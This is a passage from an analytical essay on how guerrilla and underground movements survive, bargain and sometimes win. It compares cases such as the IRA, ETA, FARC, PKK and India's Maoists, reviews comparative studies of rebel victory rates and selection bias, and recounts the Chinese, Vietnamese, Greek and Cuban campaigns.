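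These services are hard to make permanent, because the police can close a clinic or a court as soon as they find it. O'Connor also reports that the M-19 at times came close to controlling parts of Cali, and that its members could escape from there to rural strongholds nearby, so the group was not purely hidden. It still had enough of a following after it disarmed in 1990 for its party to win 19 of the 70 elected seats in the assembly that wrote Colombia's new constitution. Gustavo Petro, a former member, won the presidency in 2022 as a civilian politician.

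### Movements with almost no territory

The sizes of hidden groups are estimates, often by their enemies.

| Movement | Years active | Peak strength | Latest strength | What it sought | What it got | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 1959–2018 | No more than 500 | A few dozen by 2011 | An independent Basque state | No negotiated settlement | Stopped fighting in 2011, dissolved in 2018 |
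| Provisional IRA | 1969–2005 | About 900; over 1,000 by some estimates | A few hundred in the 1990s | British withdrawal and a united Ireland | A share in government for its allies, prisoner releases, police reform | Final ceasefire in 1997, finished disarming in 2005 |
| Al-Qaeda | Since 1988 | Thousands of trainees before 2001, far fewer sworn members | No reliable count of the core group | American withdrawal from Muslim countries and Islamic rule there | Almost nothing by agreement | Small core group with larger regional allies |
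| Islamic State since 2019 | Hidden in Iraq and Syria since March 2019 | 20,000 to 31,500 in 2014, when it ruled cities | 1,500 to 3,000 in Iraq and Syria in 2024 | A worldwide caliphate | No concessions | Raids and bombings in Iraq and Syria; stronger branches in Africa |

The two European movements lasted a long time, helped by having a refuge across a border. IRA members could cross into the Republic of Ireland, and ETA's leaders lived in south-western France until the French government began working closely with Spain in the 1980s. Sánchez-Cuenca expects groups with a sanctuary to be larger and deadlier than groups without one, though smaller than guerrilla groups that control territory. In South Armagh, next to the Irish border, the IRA was strong enough that British soldiers travelled by helicopter to avoid mines and ambushes.

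West Germany's Red Army Faction came closer to surviving by secrecy alone. It lasted from 1970 to 1998, usually with a few dozen active members at most, and achieved none of its aims. But it still had help from East Germany, where some former members lived under false names that the secret police had given them.

Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State have depended on territory as well as secrecy. Their central leaders hide, but their strongest branches operate partly in the open. In 2025 al-Qaeda's allies in Somalia and Mali were still taxing and governing people in the countryside. Dispersal alone does not explain why these movements have lasted.

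### Movements that ruled remote zones

The FARC, the Philippine New People's Army, India's Maoists and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) scattered, but they also had mountains or forests where the state seldom came. For long periods these refuges were much like Mao's base areas, though the groups are often listed as insurgents who survived by scattering.

| Movement | Years active | Peak strength | Latest strength | What it sought | What it got | How it ended or stands |
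|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARC | 1964–2016 | About 18,000 | About 7,000 fighters at disarmament | Marxist revolution and land reform | Ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms, promises of rural reform, lighter sentences | Disarmed in 2017; breakaway groups fight on |
| New People's Army | Since 1969 | About 25,000 in the 1980s | About 1,500 in early 2024, by the military's count | Communist revolution | No lasting settlement | Much reduced, still fighting in 2025 |
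| India's Maoists | Since 1967, under one party since 2004 | Roughly 10,000 armed members around 2010 | Scattered remnants | Communist revolution | No political concessions; money and jobs for those who surrender | The government declared the insurgency over in November 2026 |
| PKK | Founded 1978, at war from 1984 | Perhaps 10,000 or more in the 1990s | A few thousand | An independent Kurdish state, later self-rule | A conditional legal way home for lower ranks | Announced its dissolution in 2025; disarmament incomplete in November 2026 |

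Holding territory helped these movements build forces of thousands, and some could mass them for battle. In November 1998 more than a thousand FARC guerrillas seized Mitú, a provincial capital in the Colombian Amazon, though the army flew in troops and retook it within days. The government withdrew its forces from an area the size of Switzerland for peace talks, and the FARC ran it from 1998 to 2002. But once Colombia had better aircraft and intelligence, large camps became dangerous. The FARC still faced Shapiro's dilemma even in a remote camp just inside Ecuador, which the Colombian military bombed in 2008, killing the FARC commander Raúl Reyes and taking computers full of the group's correspondence.

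The New People's Army had no friendly border to cross, but it spread its units across the many islands and mountains of the Philippines. It grew fastest under the dictator Ferdinand Marcos and shrank after his fall in 1986, when elections gave his opponents another way to seek change. It has survived for more than half a century but is no nearer to governing the country.

India's Maoists once had the widest reach of the four. By 2010 they were carrying out violence in 96 districts, and nearly 120 million people lived under their parallel order, according to *End of the Red Corridor* (Srivastava, 2026), a newspaper column full of praise for the government. The Maoists collected levies and held their own courts in the forests. The government later set a deadline of 31 March 2026 to end the insurgency. It sent in more police, built roads and offered money, housing help and training to fighters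 who surrendered. In May 2025 its forces killed the party's general secretary, Nambala Keshava Rao. State police in Chhattisgarh, the worst-affected state, counted about 1,800 surrenders in the year before the deadline, according to Hindustan Times' *Life after the gun* (2026).

The government came close to its target but may have missed the deadline. Nearly three months after it, Srivastava still called a Maoist-free India a goal "well within reach". Hindustan Times' *One photo, many near misses* (2026) reported in September that Ganpati, a former head of the party, was still on the run. That week a court sentenced ten Maoists to death for a 2013 attack that killed 27 people.

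Prime Minister Narendra Modi declared the insurgency over on 15 November (Suryawanshi, *PM Modi declares India free from Naxalism*, 2026). Ten days later, two more Maoists surrendered (IANS, *Chhattisgarh*, 2026). In a year-end post on 6 December, Modi put the number of affected districts at zero (IANS, *PM Modi's year-end card hails 'zero' Maoist-affected districts after 60-year wait*, 2026). "Affected" is the government's label, and a district can lose it while a few armed people remain there. Still, the Maoists control far less territory than they did in 2010, and they got no political concession for what they lost.

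The PKK's war with Turkey has killed more than 40,000 people, and Turkey has held its founder, Abdullah Öcalan, in prison since 1999. In May 2025, after Öcalan called on the PKK to disarm and disband, it announced that it would. Turkey's parliament passed a law on PKK members on 10 August 2026, by 468 votes to 88. Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) reports that lower-ranking members who took no part in killings may return from northern Iraq, but the law excludes Öcalan and other senior leaders.

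This relief applies only after the security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist and given up all its weapons, and Turkey's National Security Council confirms the finding, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). Kurdistan24's *Turkey to Monitor 72 PKK Camps as Disarmament Process Enters Implementation Phase* (2026) reports that Turkish intelligence planned to watch 72 PKK camps as the fighters left. Since Turkey knew about that many camps, the PKK was relying on mountains and a border at least as much as on secrecy.

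The PKK worries about the order of events. Cemil Bayik, one of its leaders, complained in September that the law did not clearly link giving up weapons to a move into democratic politics, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms*. A group that can bargain only by threatening violence loses that leverage when it disarms, and the government then has less reason to keep its promises. But the government does not want to grant reforms before the threat has gone. By 26 November the PKK had left some of its shelters but still had its main headquarters in northern Iraq, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Erdoğan chairs 2026’s last security board meeting* (2026).

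### Why the IRA could keep a bargain

A government that bargains with a hidden group needs to believe that the people it is negotiating with can stop the violence. In the inequality above, that belief is p. *Between Ballots and Bullets* (Duhart, 2017) argues that this belief helps explain why the IRA reached a settlement and ETA did not. The Irish republican movement was centralised, and the IRA kept to agreements made by Sinn Féin, its allied political party. The Basque separatist movement was a looser collection of organisations that repeatedly failed to coordinate their peace efforts, so ETA could veto what its political allies had agreed.

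When talks went badly, the IRA and ETA each broke a ceasefire with a bomb that killed two people, the IRA in London's Docklands in February 1996 and ETA at Madrid airport in December 2006. But the IRA restored its ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin's leaders went back into talks. Some IRA members left in protest and formed the Real IRA, which killed 29 people at Omagh in August 1998. Centralisation did not prevent a split, but most of the organisation and its weapons stayed with the leaders who wanted a deal. ETA's political allies did not have that kind of control over ETA, and the Spanish government gave up on the talks.

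Duhart also blames Spanish law. Britain's restrictions fell mainly on the IRA's ordinary members, and Sinn Féin remained legal. Spain defined ETA so broadly that its courts treated many non-violent separatists as part of it. The courts banned the separatist party Batasuna in 2003, and in 2009 police arrested its best-known leader, Arnaldo Otegi, while he was trying to turn the movement away from violence. Spain was locking up some of the people who might have raised p, which was already low.

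Two cases cannot prove that centralised movements bargain better, and these two differed in other important ways. The IRA killed more than 1,600 people in a conflict centred on a region of 1.5 million, while ETA killed just over 800 in a population more than twice as large. Relative to population, H was therefore at least four times higher in Northern Ireland. V was probably lower there, since a British minister said publicly in 1990 that Britain had no selfish strategic or economic interest in staying, while Spain's constitution declares the nation indivisible. So Britain might well have settled with a less centralised IRA, and Spain might have refused to settle even with a disciplined ETA.

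Centralisation also has a drawback, because a government can use the links through which leaders control their members, as the French did in Algiers and the British did through Stakeknife.

ETA ended its campaign in 2011 with no agreement on independence. By then the police had arrested one set of leaders after another, and its own political allies were pressing it to stop. The Basque region had gained its own parliament, police and taxes around 1980, but Spain had negotiated these with parties that stood in elections, and ETA had rejected the result. Historians disagree about whether ETA's violence led the Spanish government to concede more. ETA's former allies have done much better in peacetime, and in 2024 their left-wing separatist coalition, EH Bildu, tied for the most seats in the Basque parliament.

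### What the 1998 agreement was worth

Under the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, the IRA's supporters gained more than those of any other movement discussed here that held no territory. The agreement created a regional government in which parties from both communities had to share power, and Sinn Féin had two ministers in it by the end of 1999. Britain and Ireland released more than 400 prisoners, republican and loyalist, within about two years. A reformed police service replaced one that many Catholics distrusted. Unlike the PKK, the IRA did not have to disarm first. It gave up its first weapons only in October 2001 and finished disarming in September 2005, so it could see whether Britain kept its promises before giving up all its weapons.

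The IRA had fought to take Northern Ireland out of the United Kingdom, but the agreement kept it in unless a majority there voted to leave, a condition the IRA had always rejected. Some of the gains had been on offer long before. In December 1973 the British and Irish governments and several local parties agreed at Sunningdale, in England, on a power-sharing government with links to Dublin. The IRA opposed it and went on fighting, and a strike by Protestant workers brought the new government down the following May. Seamus Mallon, a nationalist politician who had always opposed the IRA, called the 1998 agreement "Sunningdale for slow learners".

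The joke is a little unfair, because Sunningdale released no convicted prisoners on that scale and had no place for Sinn Féin. The British government brought Sinn Féin into the later talks largely because it could secure the IRA's agreement. Violence therefore helped the party get into the talks, but its growth afterwards came from votes. Sinn Féin became the largest party in Northern Ireland's assembly in 2022, seventeen years after the IRA finished disarming, and in February 2024 Michelle O'Neill became the first Irish republican to lead the government there.

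## How often guerrillas win, according to comparative studies

The IRA won concessions and ETA did not, but another pair of movements might have fared differently. To find out how often guerrillas win, researchers have compiled lists of dozens or hundreds of wars and recorded how each one ended. In two of the main lists, guerrilla wars tend to last about ten years, but the rebels' success rate is about three times as high in one list as in the other.

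### Wars with and without front lines

Balcells and Kalyvas began with 147 civil wars between 1944 and 2004 that met a threshold of 1,000 deaths. Figures in their notes imply that 78 were irregular, 49 were conventional, and 20 were fought between two weak sides. The irregular wars that had ended lasted 113 months on average, and the conventional ones 40. Many of the unfinished wars were long, and an estimate that allows for them raises the averages to 140 months for irregular wars and 44 for conventional ones.

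Governments won 66 percent of the irregular wars and rebels 11 percent, and 22 percent ended in a draw. In conventional wars, rebels won about 40 percent and governments 38 percent. When both sides were weak, half of the wars ended in a draw. A war counts as a rebel victory if the government gave in to all or nearly all of the rebels' demands, so guerrillas could win without taking the capital.

The countries where guerrillas fight may differ from others in ways that affect who wins. So Balcells and Kalyvas compared the types of war while holding constant the country's income, population and terrain, the length of the war and any outside support. The odds of a rebel victory were still about four times as high in conventional wars as in irregular ones. This estimate is rough because there were few rebel victories, and the data are consistent with anything from 1.3 to 13 times.

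They repeated the test on a second dataset, which covers 1946 to 2008 and includes conflicts that killed more than 100 people in a year. This lower threshold brings in small revolts against strong states, such as the one in Argentina in the mid-1970s. In this dataset the odds of a rebel victory were about two and a half times as high in conventional wars, but the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 7.6, so there may be no difference. In both datasets, governments' odds of winning a conventional war were about a third of their odds of winning an irregular one, so we can be fairly confident that governments do better against guerrillas than against regular rebel armies. We are less sure how much of that difference is due to more rebel victories in conventional wars and how much to more draws.

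In 2022, Parsons and colleagues tried to reproduce 14 results from Balcells and Kalyvas using the original data and code. They reproduced ten and could not check the other four because the code was missing. Reproducing the results checks the calculations, but not the judgements about which wars were irregular and who won them.

### Eighty-nine insurgencies

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki 2010), a RAND study for the US Marine Corps, counted insurgencies without dividing them by type of war. It started with a list of 127 compiled by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, then dropped some cases and added others to reach 89. A single RAND researcher judged the outcome of each case. By 2006, when the data were collected, governments had won 28 of the wars and insurgents 26, while 19 had ended with neither side getting all it wanted and 16 had no clear ending yet.

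| Wars that had ended | Government won | Rebels won | Draw or mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and Kalyvas, irregular | 66% | 11% | 22% |
| Balcells and Kalyvas, conventional | 38% | About 40% | About 22% |
| Connable and Libicki, all insurgencies | 38% | 36% | 26% |

The gap between 11 and 36 percent probably comes mostly from how the two studies sort wars. Connable and Libicki count a war as an insurgency regardless of how the rebels were fighting by the end. They therefore count Vietnam as an insurgent victory, although North Vietnamese regulars with tanks took Saigon in 1975. Balcells and Kalyvas classify a war by how the two sides were fighting when it ended, so a war in which guerrillas built a regular army can count as conventional. Connable and Libicki also count winning territory or a marked recognition of minority rights as victory.

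The median insurgency in the RAND study lasted ten years, close to Balcells and Kalyvas's average of 113 months. Insurgents clearly do not win just by lasting, although many guerrilla leaders have believed that time is on their side. Mao thought that a movement with the support of 15 to 25 percent of the population was practically impossible to destroy. Among the RAND insurgencies that ended in a clear victory within ten years, insurgents won 13 and governments 11. Among those that lasted longer, governments won 17 and insurgents 13. Among those that lasted more than twenty years, governments won seven and insurgents three, but this is weak evidence, since a fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads seven or more times in about one try out of six. Connable and Libicki themselves describe the link between time and outcome as weak.

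Averages are also a poor guide to any one war. Connable and Libicki finished their study soon after the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers' last force. They thought the next five to ten years would most likely bring long negotiations, amnesties and at least one extremist splinter group or set of hidden cells. No treaty or new guerrilla campaign followed.

In the RAND cases, insurgents with a unified hierarchy did better than loose networks. This seems to be only limited evidence against dividing a movement into cells, because the networks may have lost partly because they were fighting in places with strong police forces. Connable and Libicki also found that urban groups were more often networks, and that insurgencies rarely won in middle-income, urbanised countries. A movement can also combine cells with a hierarchy, as the IRA did when it put many of its members into cells under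 a central command.

### Sponsors and sanctuaries

Insurgents with a state sponsor won about two wars for every one they lost, counting only wars with a clear winner. When the sponsor withdrew completely, they lost four for every one they won. Those with no sponsor won three wars and lost 18. Connable and Libicki call the effect of losing a sponsor one of their strongest statistical findings.

The figures may overstate the effect of foreign support, because a government can choose to back rebels who already look likely to win and drop those who are failing. Greece offers a partial test, since Yugoslavia stopped helping the Communist guerrillas there for a reason that had little to do with how well they were fighting. It had given them refuge, weapons and training from 1945. Then its leader, Tito, quarrelled with Stalin while the Greek Communists kept their ties to Moscow, and in July 1949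 Tito closed the border. The guerrillas lost their main refuge and supply route, and the war ended that year.

But other things had changed in Greece too. The army had American help and a respected new commander, and had roughly doubled since 1946 to nearly 200,000 men. The guerrillas, who had about 20,000 men, had begun to hold ground in the mountains, which gave the army a fixed target. By early summer the guerrillas were on the defensive. Tito's decision probably sped up a defeat that was already likely, so Greece is evidence against strongholds as well as for the value of a sponsor.

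Fearon and Laitin's *Civil War Termination* (2013) looked more closely at how such changes end wars, using the histories of 30 randomly chosen civil wars. Changes in foreign intervention that shifted the military balance commonly ended the fighting, and new leaders on either side sometimes did too. Balcells and Kalyvas are less certain about outside help. In their main test, it made no clear difference to who won, though in another version, support for rebels was linked to rebel victory.

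Sanctuary raises a similar problem. Connable and Libicki separated insurgents whose hosts sheltered them willingly from those whose hosts did not want them but could not keep them out.

| Sanctuary | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed result | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| From an unwilling host | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| From a willing host | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

Among wars with a clear winner, insurgents without sanctuary won three of 16, and those with sanctuary from a willing host won 20 of 32. But Seth Jones told Manea that he found no strong link between sanctuary and victory. He had studied 181 insurgencies since the Second World War, according to RAND's *New Book Provides a Timely Guide to Understanding Insurgency Warfare* (2016).

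The two findings may be compatible. A government that willingly shelters rebels often also gives them money and weapons, and Connable and Libicki suspect that sanctuary is partly a sign of this wider support. Jones found that insurgents were more likely to lose when they failed to get help from a great power. If he compared groups with similar outside support, much of the apparent benefit of sanctuary could disappear. He also had twice as many cases and may have defined sanctuary differently. The safest reading is that a friendly state helps insurgents, and that a border the army can't cross helps them less when they have no such state behind them.

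### Terrorism and long wars

Fortna (2015), in *Do Terrorists Win?*, points out that most studies of whether terrorism works lack a proper comparison. Few rebels of any kind win, so a low success rate among terrorist groups doesn't show that terrorism hurts their chances. Fortna compared rebel groups that used terrorism in civil wars with rebel groups that did not. Those that used terrorism fought longer wars and were less likely to win.

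This is close to the pattern for guerrilla war in general, and it matters for dispersal because hidden groups rely heavily on bombs, though hiding does not force them to bomb crowds. In the RAND study, insurgents who used terror indiscriminately won five wars and lost 11, while those who chose their targets more carefully won 14 and lost eight. Connable and Libicki add that indiscriminate terror is often a sign of weakness or overconfidence. A group may turn to bombing civilians partly because it is already losing and can no longer attack soldiers.

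Jones similarly concluded that virtually no insurgents who killed civilians as ruthlessly as the Islamic State had won. In 2016 RAND quoted him predicting that this brutality would bring the group down, and it lost its cities soon afterwards. But the Taliban, whose bombs also killed thousands of Afghan civilians, took Kabul in 2021. A group that kills civilians may lose support and still defeat a government whose army is collapsing.

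### Why estimates run from a tenth to a third

*Rethinking rebel victory in civil war* (Young and Florea, 2025) collects several estimates of how often rebels have won civil wars since 1945, and they vary widely. One study puts the share at about 10 percent, and data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden support that figure. The Correlates of War dataset gives 21 percent, and another estimate is as high as one in three.

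Much of the difference comes from which conflicts researchers include. If rebels had won 30 times, for example, that would be a third of 90 large wars but a tenth of 300 conflicts of all sizes. The Correlates of War dataset includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, while Uppsala's includes those with as few as 25. In Balcells and Kalyvas's first dataset, which has a high threshold, rebels won roughly 29 of the 127 irregular and conventional wars, or 23 percent.

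The measured rate of victory also depends on how a study decides that a conflict has ended. The Uppsala programme (UCDP) records an ending as "low activity" when fighting continues but kills too few people to stay in the data, so these endings add no victory for either side. By contrast, RAND reports that roughly three quarters of the insurgencies in Jones's study ended in a battlefield victory for one side. Definitions of rebel victory differ too. UCDP requires the rebels to drive out the government or defeat it comprehensively, while Balcells and Kalyvas also count a government's surrender to the rebels' demands.

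Researchers can disagree about what rebels have won by overthrowing a government. Young and Florea argue that rebel victories differ in how dangerous the old regime remains, how much outsiders contributed and how divided the winners are. Rwandan troops did much of the fighting when Laurent Kabila's rebels took power in Zaire in 1997. Somali rebels drove out President Siad Barre in 1991 and then fought one another, and none of them came to rule the country. Counting both cases as rebel victories makes rebellion look more successful than a count based on who governed afterwards.

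These rules can also make rebels appear to win less often than before. Suppose rebels won 13 of every 100 conflicts that ended during the Cold War. Later, half of the rebels who could have won accept a peace deal instead, which leaves six or seven victories. The data also include 60 more small conflicts that fade out. Rebels now win about 4 percent of the conflicts that end, although they are no weaker than before. Something like this may have happened. Young and Florea cite research by Lise Morjé Howard and Alexandra Stark that attributes a decline in complete victories to a growing expectation that civil wars should end in negotiation.

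Balcells and Kalyvas found no decline in rebel victories. In their first dataset, once they held the type of war constant, the odds of a rebel victory were more than three times as high after 1990. Their second dataset shows almost no change. They also found that about a quarter of new wars were irregular after 1991, compared with two thirds during the Cold War. So a change in the overall rate of rebel victory is weak evidence of whether guerrillas are doing better or worse.

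### Do guerrillas lose because they hide?

These counts don't show that a rebel group would win more often if it stopped hiding. As Kalyvas argued, groups go underground when they are weak, and weak groups would probably lose more often whatever they did.

Raw win rates can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Of 150 rebel groups, 50 are strong and have a 40 percent chance of winning, while 100 are weak and have a 10 percent chance. Whether a group hides or fights in the open doesn't affect its chances. Forty of the strong groups and ten of the weak ones fight in the open, and the rest hide. On average, 34 percent of the groups that fight in the open would win, compared with 13 percent of those that hide, because a larger share of the groups in the open are strong.

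| | Strong groups | Weak groups | Expected victories | Share that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight in the open | 40 | 10 | 17 | 34% |
| Hide | 10 | 90 | 13 | 13% |

Hiding had no effect on a group's chances, though comparing only the last column would suggest that it cut them by more than half. Hiding could have the worse record even if it helped every weak group that tried it.

The RAND study may contain a real example of the same problem. Governments that got foreign troops or air support did no better than those that got no significant help. But governments are more likely to ask for foreign troops when they are losing, so the support may still have helped. Connable and Libicki offer other explanations too, including badly timed help and armies that come to depend on it.

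Balcells and Kalyvas cannot separate the effect of hiding from the effect of weakness by holding other factors constant, because they define an irregular war partly by the rebels' military weakness. They do not claim to have done so, and they read their results as evidence that the two sides' relative strength affects who wins. The wars between two weak sides fit this reading. Rebels in those wars also had light weapons, but they faced weak armies, and half the wars ended in a draw. There were only 20 such wars, so the comparison is imprecise.

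The type of government also seems to matter. In the RAND study, regimes that were democracies only in name won one of their seven wars with a clear winner. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents did not need to be militarily strong to win, and that strength could backfire by frightening a government into fighting harder. Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015) note in *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)* that recent research on civil wars has given more weight to factors such as political and economic programmes than to military capability. If such programmes matter a great deal, military weakness explains less of the guerrillas' poor record.

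A fair test would compare guerrilla groups that hid with groups that held ground, where both were equally weak and faced similar governments. None of these studies does that. The closest evidence comes from individual cases such as Fallujah and Marawi, where weak defenders held ground and lost. Their defeats suggest that a weak group could easily do worse if it stopped hiding.

### Guerrillas who became armies

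Successful guerrillas often become conventional armies. They capture heavy weapons, form regular units and fight their last battles along front lines, as the Chinese Communists did in 1948 and 1949. If researchers then classify the war as conventional, they don't count the victory as a guerrilla win. Groups that never grow strong enough to make this change are still classified as irregular, which makes guerrilla war look less successful than it is.

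Balcells and Kalyvas classify each war by its type at the end for their main test of who won, and report that twelve of the 147 wars changed type along the way. Even twelve wars can affect the results because there were few rebel victories. At the reported rates, rebels won about nine of the 78 irregular wars and 20 of the 49 conventional ones. If some of those conventional victories came in wars that began as guerrilla campaigns, counting them as irregular would change the rates a great deal.

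| Rebel victories moved to the irregular column | Rebels' share of irregular wars | Rebels' share of conventional wars |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 40% |
| Six | 18% | 33% |
| Twelve | 23% | 22% |

The difference disappears in the last row. That is an extreme case, because it requires all twelve wars to have started as guerrilla campaigns and ended as conventional rebel victories. Some may have changed in the other direction, and a guerrilla force can also become an army and lose, as the Tamil Tigers did. Balcells and Kalyvas also checked their results using the type of war at the start, and still conclude that guerrilla war favours governments. But the size of the guerrillas' disadvantage depends heavily on those twelve wars.

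If the Taliban's war stayed irregular to the end, counting their 2021 victory would raise the share of irregular wars won by rebels from about 11 percent to about 13 percent.

The RAND study groups all insurgencies together, which avoids the problem of wars that change type but means it cannot show which way of fighting won the war. Its figure of 36 percent includes movements that survived as guerrillas and won as armies, so it overstates the chances of a movement that stays dispersed throughout. The 11 percent figure may be closer, although it still includes guerrillas who won because a friendly state helped them or the government they were fighting collapsed.

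### The groups that never enter the data

Most rebellions that fail quickly leave little trace. Connable and Libicki cite an estimate that every Latin American rising on the Cuban model failed, so completely that even the groups' names are lost. If police arrest twenty conspirators before their first attack, no list of wars will include the defeated insurgency. Connable and Libicki's figure of ten years applies to insurgencies that survive this early stage.

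The effect on survival rates could be large. Suppose the police break up 70 of 100 new groups after an average of six months, before those groups have killed enough people to count as being at war. The other 30 last ten years on average. A researcher who saw only those 30 would report that insurgencies last ten years, while the average for all 100 is less than three and a half. If 11 percent of the survivors won, about 3 percent of all the groups would have won.

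Studies that include only conflicts above a minimum number of deaths probably leave out more failures among dispersed groups than among groups that hold ground. The five-month siege of Marawi killed about 1,100 people, enough on its own to reach Balcells and Kalyvas's threshold. Underground groups typically kill only a handful of people, so most never come close to that threshold.

However, some of the missing groups, such as ETA and the Red Army Faction, lasted for decades without killing 1,000 people. Leaving out groups like these makes hidden movements look less durable, while leaving out the ones that the police caught early has the opposite effect. Groups caught early were probably much more common, but nobody has a full list of either kind.

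## How some movements went from survival to power

Most guerrilla movements never govern a country, but a few have. The Chinese Communists, the Viet Minh, Fidel Castro's rebels in Cuba and the Taliban all spent years hiding or living in remote areas before taking power. So did Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024. All five had somewhere to recover and some help from outside, and all eventually massed their forces to take towns.

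| Movement | Base area | Outside help | When it massed | State of its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communists | Jiangxi until 1934, then Yan'an, then northern Manchuria | Soviet occupation of Manchuria and Japanese weapons | Autumn 1948 | Worn out by the war with Japan, with a collapsing currency |
| Viet Minh | Mountains between Hanoi and the Chinese border | Chinese weapons, training and advisers from 1950 | Successfully in 1950 and 1954, too soon in 1951 | France was looking for a settlement by late 1953 |
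| Castro's rebels | The Sierra Maestra in eastern Cuba | Money and arms from exiles; an American arms embargo on the government | December 1958 | Demoralised army, no longer backed by Washington |
| Taliban | Rural Afghanistan, with a sanctuary in Pakistan | Pakistan | Summer 2021 | American troops and contractors were leaving |
| HTS | Idlib, in north-western Syria | Turkey | November 2024 | Its Russian and Iranian allies were busy elsewhere |

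### China, 1934 to 1949

In the early 1930s the Chinese Communists governed about three million people in the hills of Jiangxi, in the south-east. They had beaten several Nationalist offensives by letting the columns march in and then ambushing them. In the next offensive Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, advanced slowly and built thousands of blockhouses, which left few exposed columns to ambush. The party's leaders tried to defend fixed lines and lost heavily. Mao later blamed these rivals, but his own methods might not have worked against blockhouses either.

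About 86,000 people broke out in October 1934, and fewer than 10,000 reached the poor hill country of Shaanxi, in the north-west, a year later. Chiang was preparing to destroy the survivors in December 1936 when one of his generals kidnapped him and pressed him to join the Communists against Japan. The Japanese invaded the following July, drove the Nationalists out of the coastal cities that supplied most of their taxes, and destroyed many of their best divisions. The Communists spread from their new headquarters at Yan'an through the countryside behind Japanese lines. By 1945 they claimed about 900,000 regular soldiers and base areas with more than 90 million people.

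The Nationalists still had roughly three times as many troops as the Communists in 1946. But the Soviet army had occupied Manchuria, China's industrial north-east, in August 1945. It let the Communists in and left them Japanese weapons, though historians dispute how many. In the spring of 1946 Mao ordered his commander there, Lin Biao, to hold the railway town of Siping, but the Nationalists broke through after about a month. Lin retreated north across the Songhua River, where an American-brokered truce gave him time to recruit and train. When the Nationalists marched on Yan'an in March 1947, Mao abandoned it rather than repeat the mistake he had made at Siping.

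Chiang, meanwhile, kept some of his best divisions in Manchurian cities that he could supply only by air or along railways the Communists kept cutting. Lin attacked in September 1948 with about 700,000 men, and the Nationalists lost some 470,000 in less than two months. They lost two more huge battles that winter, and Mao proclaimed the People's Republic on 1 October 1949. By then inflation had made Nationalist money almost worthless and whole units were changing sides. Many switched after a Communist army had surrounded them, so the government's collapse resulted largely from its defeats in battle.

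### Giap's first attempt at the delta

The Communist victory in China gave the Viet Minh a friendly state on their border. Until then they had fought mostly in small units from the mountains north of Hanoi, and had formed their first division only in August 1949. In 1950 China began to arm and train whole Viet Minh regiments on its own soil, where the French could not attack them. That autumn the Viet Minh commander, Giap, massed his troops against the French posts along the border. The French lost about 5,000 men and abandoned Lang Son, leaving behind enough weapons to equip a division.

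Giap then attacked the Red River delta. In January 1951 two of his divisions attacked Vinh Yen, about 50 kilometres from Hanoi. General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny, the new French commander, flew in reserves and had his aircraft drop napalm on the massed infantry. The French put the Viet Minh dead at about 6,000. In March Giap tried again at Mao Khe, where French warships could shell his men from the river. From late May he attacked along the Day River, where French gunboats cut his supply lines, and he gave up in June.

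In the delta, the French were close to their depots and had roads, rivers and airfields, while Giap's men had left their depots behind. Three years later, at Dien Bien Phu, the French were far from help. Giap also had heavier guns by then, so distance was only part of the difference. He could try again because his beaten divisions were able to retreat to mountains that the French could not occupy, and because China replaced what he had lost. By 1953 he had six infantry divisions and one of artillery and engineers.

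### The Greek communists in 1949

The Greek communists also massed too soon, but they did not get a second chance. In December 1947 they tried and failed to capture Konitsa, a town near the Albanian border, as a capital for the government they had just announced. Their commander, Markos Vafiadis, wanted to keep fighting a guerrilla war, but the party leader, Nikos Zachariadis, wanted regular brigades that could hold ground. By early 1949 Zachariadis had removed him.

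Zachariadis put perhaps 12,000 fighters into two mountain blocks, Vitsi and Grammos. The guerrillas had held Grammos for about two months in the summer of 1948 before slipping away. In August 1949 the Greek army took Vitsi in a week and then Grammos in another, while American dive-bombers attacked the positions. Tito had closed the Yugoslav border the month before, so the survivors fled into Albania. Its leader, Enver Hoxha, had announced that he would disarm them.

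Staying dispersed might not have saved the Greek communists. Several thousand guerrillas in the Peloponnese had no fortified line to defend, but in the winter of 1948–49 the army arrested their suspected supporters in large numbers, then hunted down the bands and had destroyed them by spring. The government had already moved hundreds of thousands of villagers out of the northern mountains, which left the guerrillas there short of food, recruits and information. Holding Vitsi and Grammos probably made the defeat quicker and more complete, but the communists had lost most of what they needed to survive before those battles began.

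### Cuba, where a few hundred were enough

Castro landed in eastern Cuba in December 1956 with 81 companions. The army attacked them within days, and only about twenty regrouped in the Sierra Maestra. Supporters in the cities sent them recruits, money and weapons. In April 1958 those supporters called a general strike, which is a kind of massing for an underground movement, and the police crushed it in a day.

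That summer President Fulgencio Batista sent about 10,000 soldiers into the mountains after some 300 guerrillas. The soldiers were mostly young recruits with little reason to die for him. They fought badly, and one battalion surrendered. At the end of August two guerrilla columns, with about 230 men in total, set off on foot for central Cuba, where they joined other rebels. In late December Che Guevara, with fewer than 400 men, attacked the city of Santa Clara and captured an armoured train full of soldiers and weapons. Batista flew out of the country early on 1 January 1959.

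Batista's army had roughly 40,000 men on paper, and most of them never fought Guevara. The United States had stopped sending Batista arms in March 1958, and in December its ambassador told him that the US government no longer thought he could stay in power. One of his generals had met Castro to discuss a ceasefire. Castro mattered a great deal because he had survived, won some battles and become the best-known alternative to Batista. But he never built anything like Lin Biao's army, and with a few hundred men he could hardly have taken Havana from soldiers willing to defend it.

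### The Taliban, 2001 to 2021

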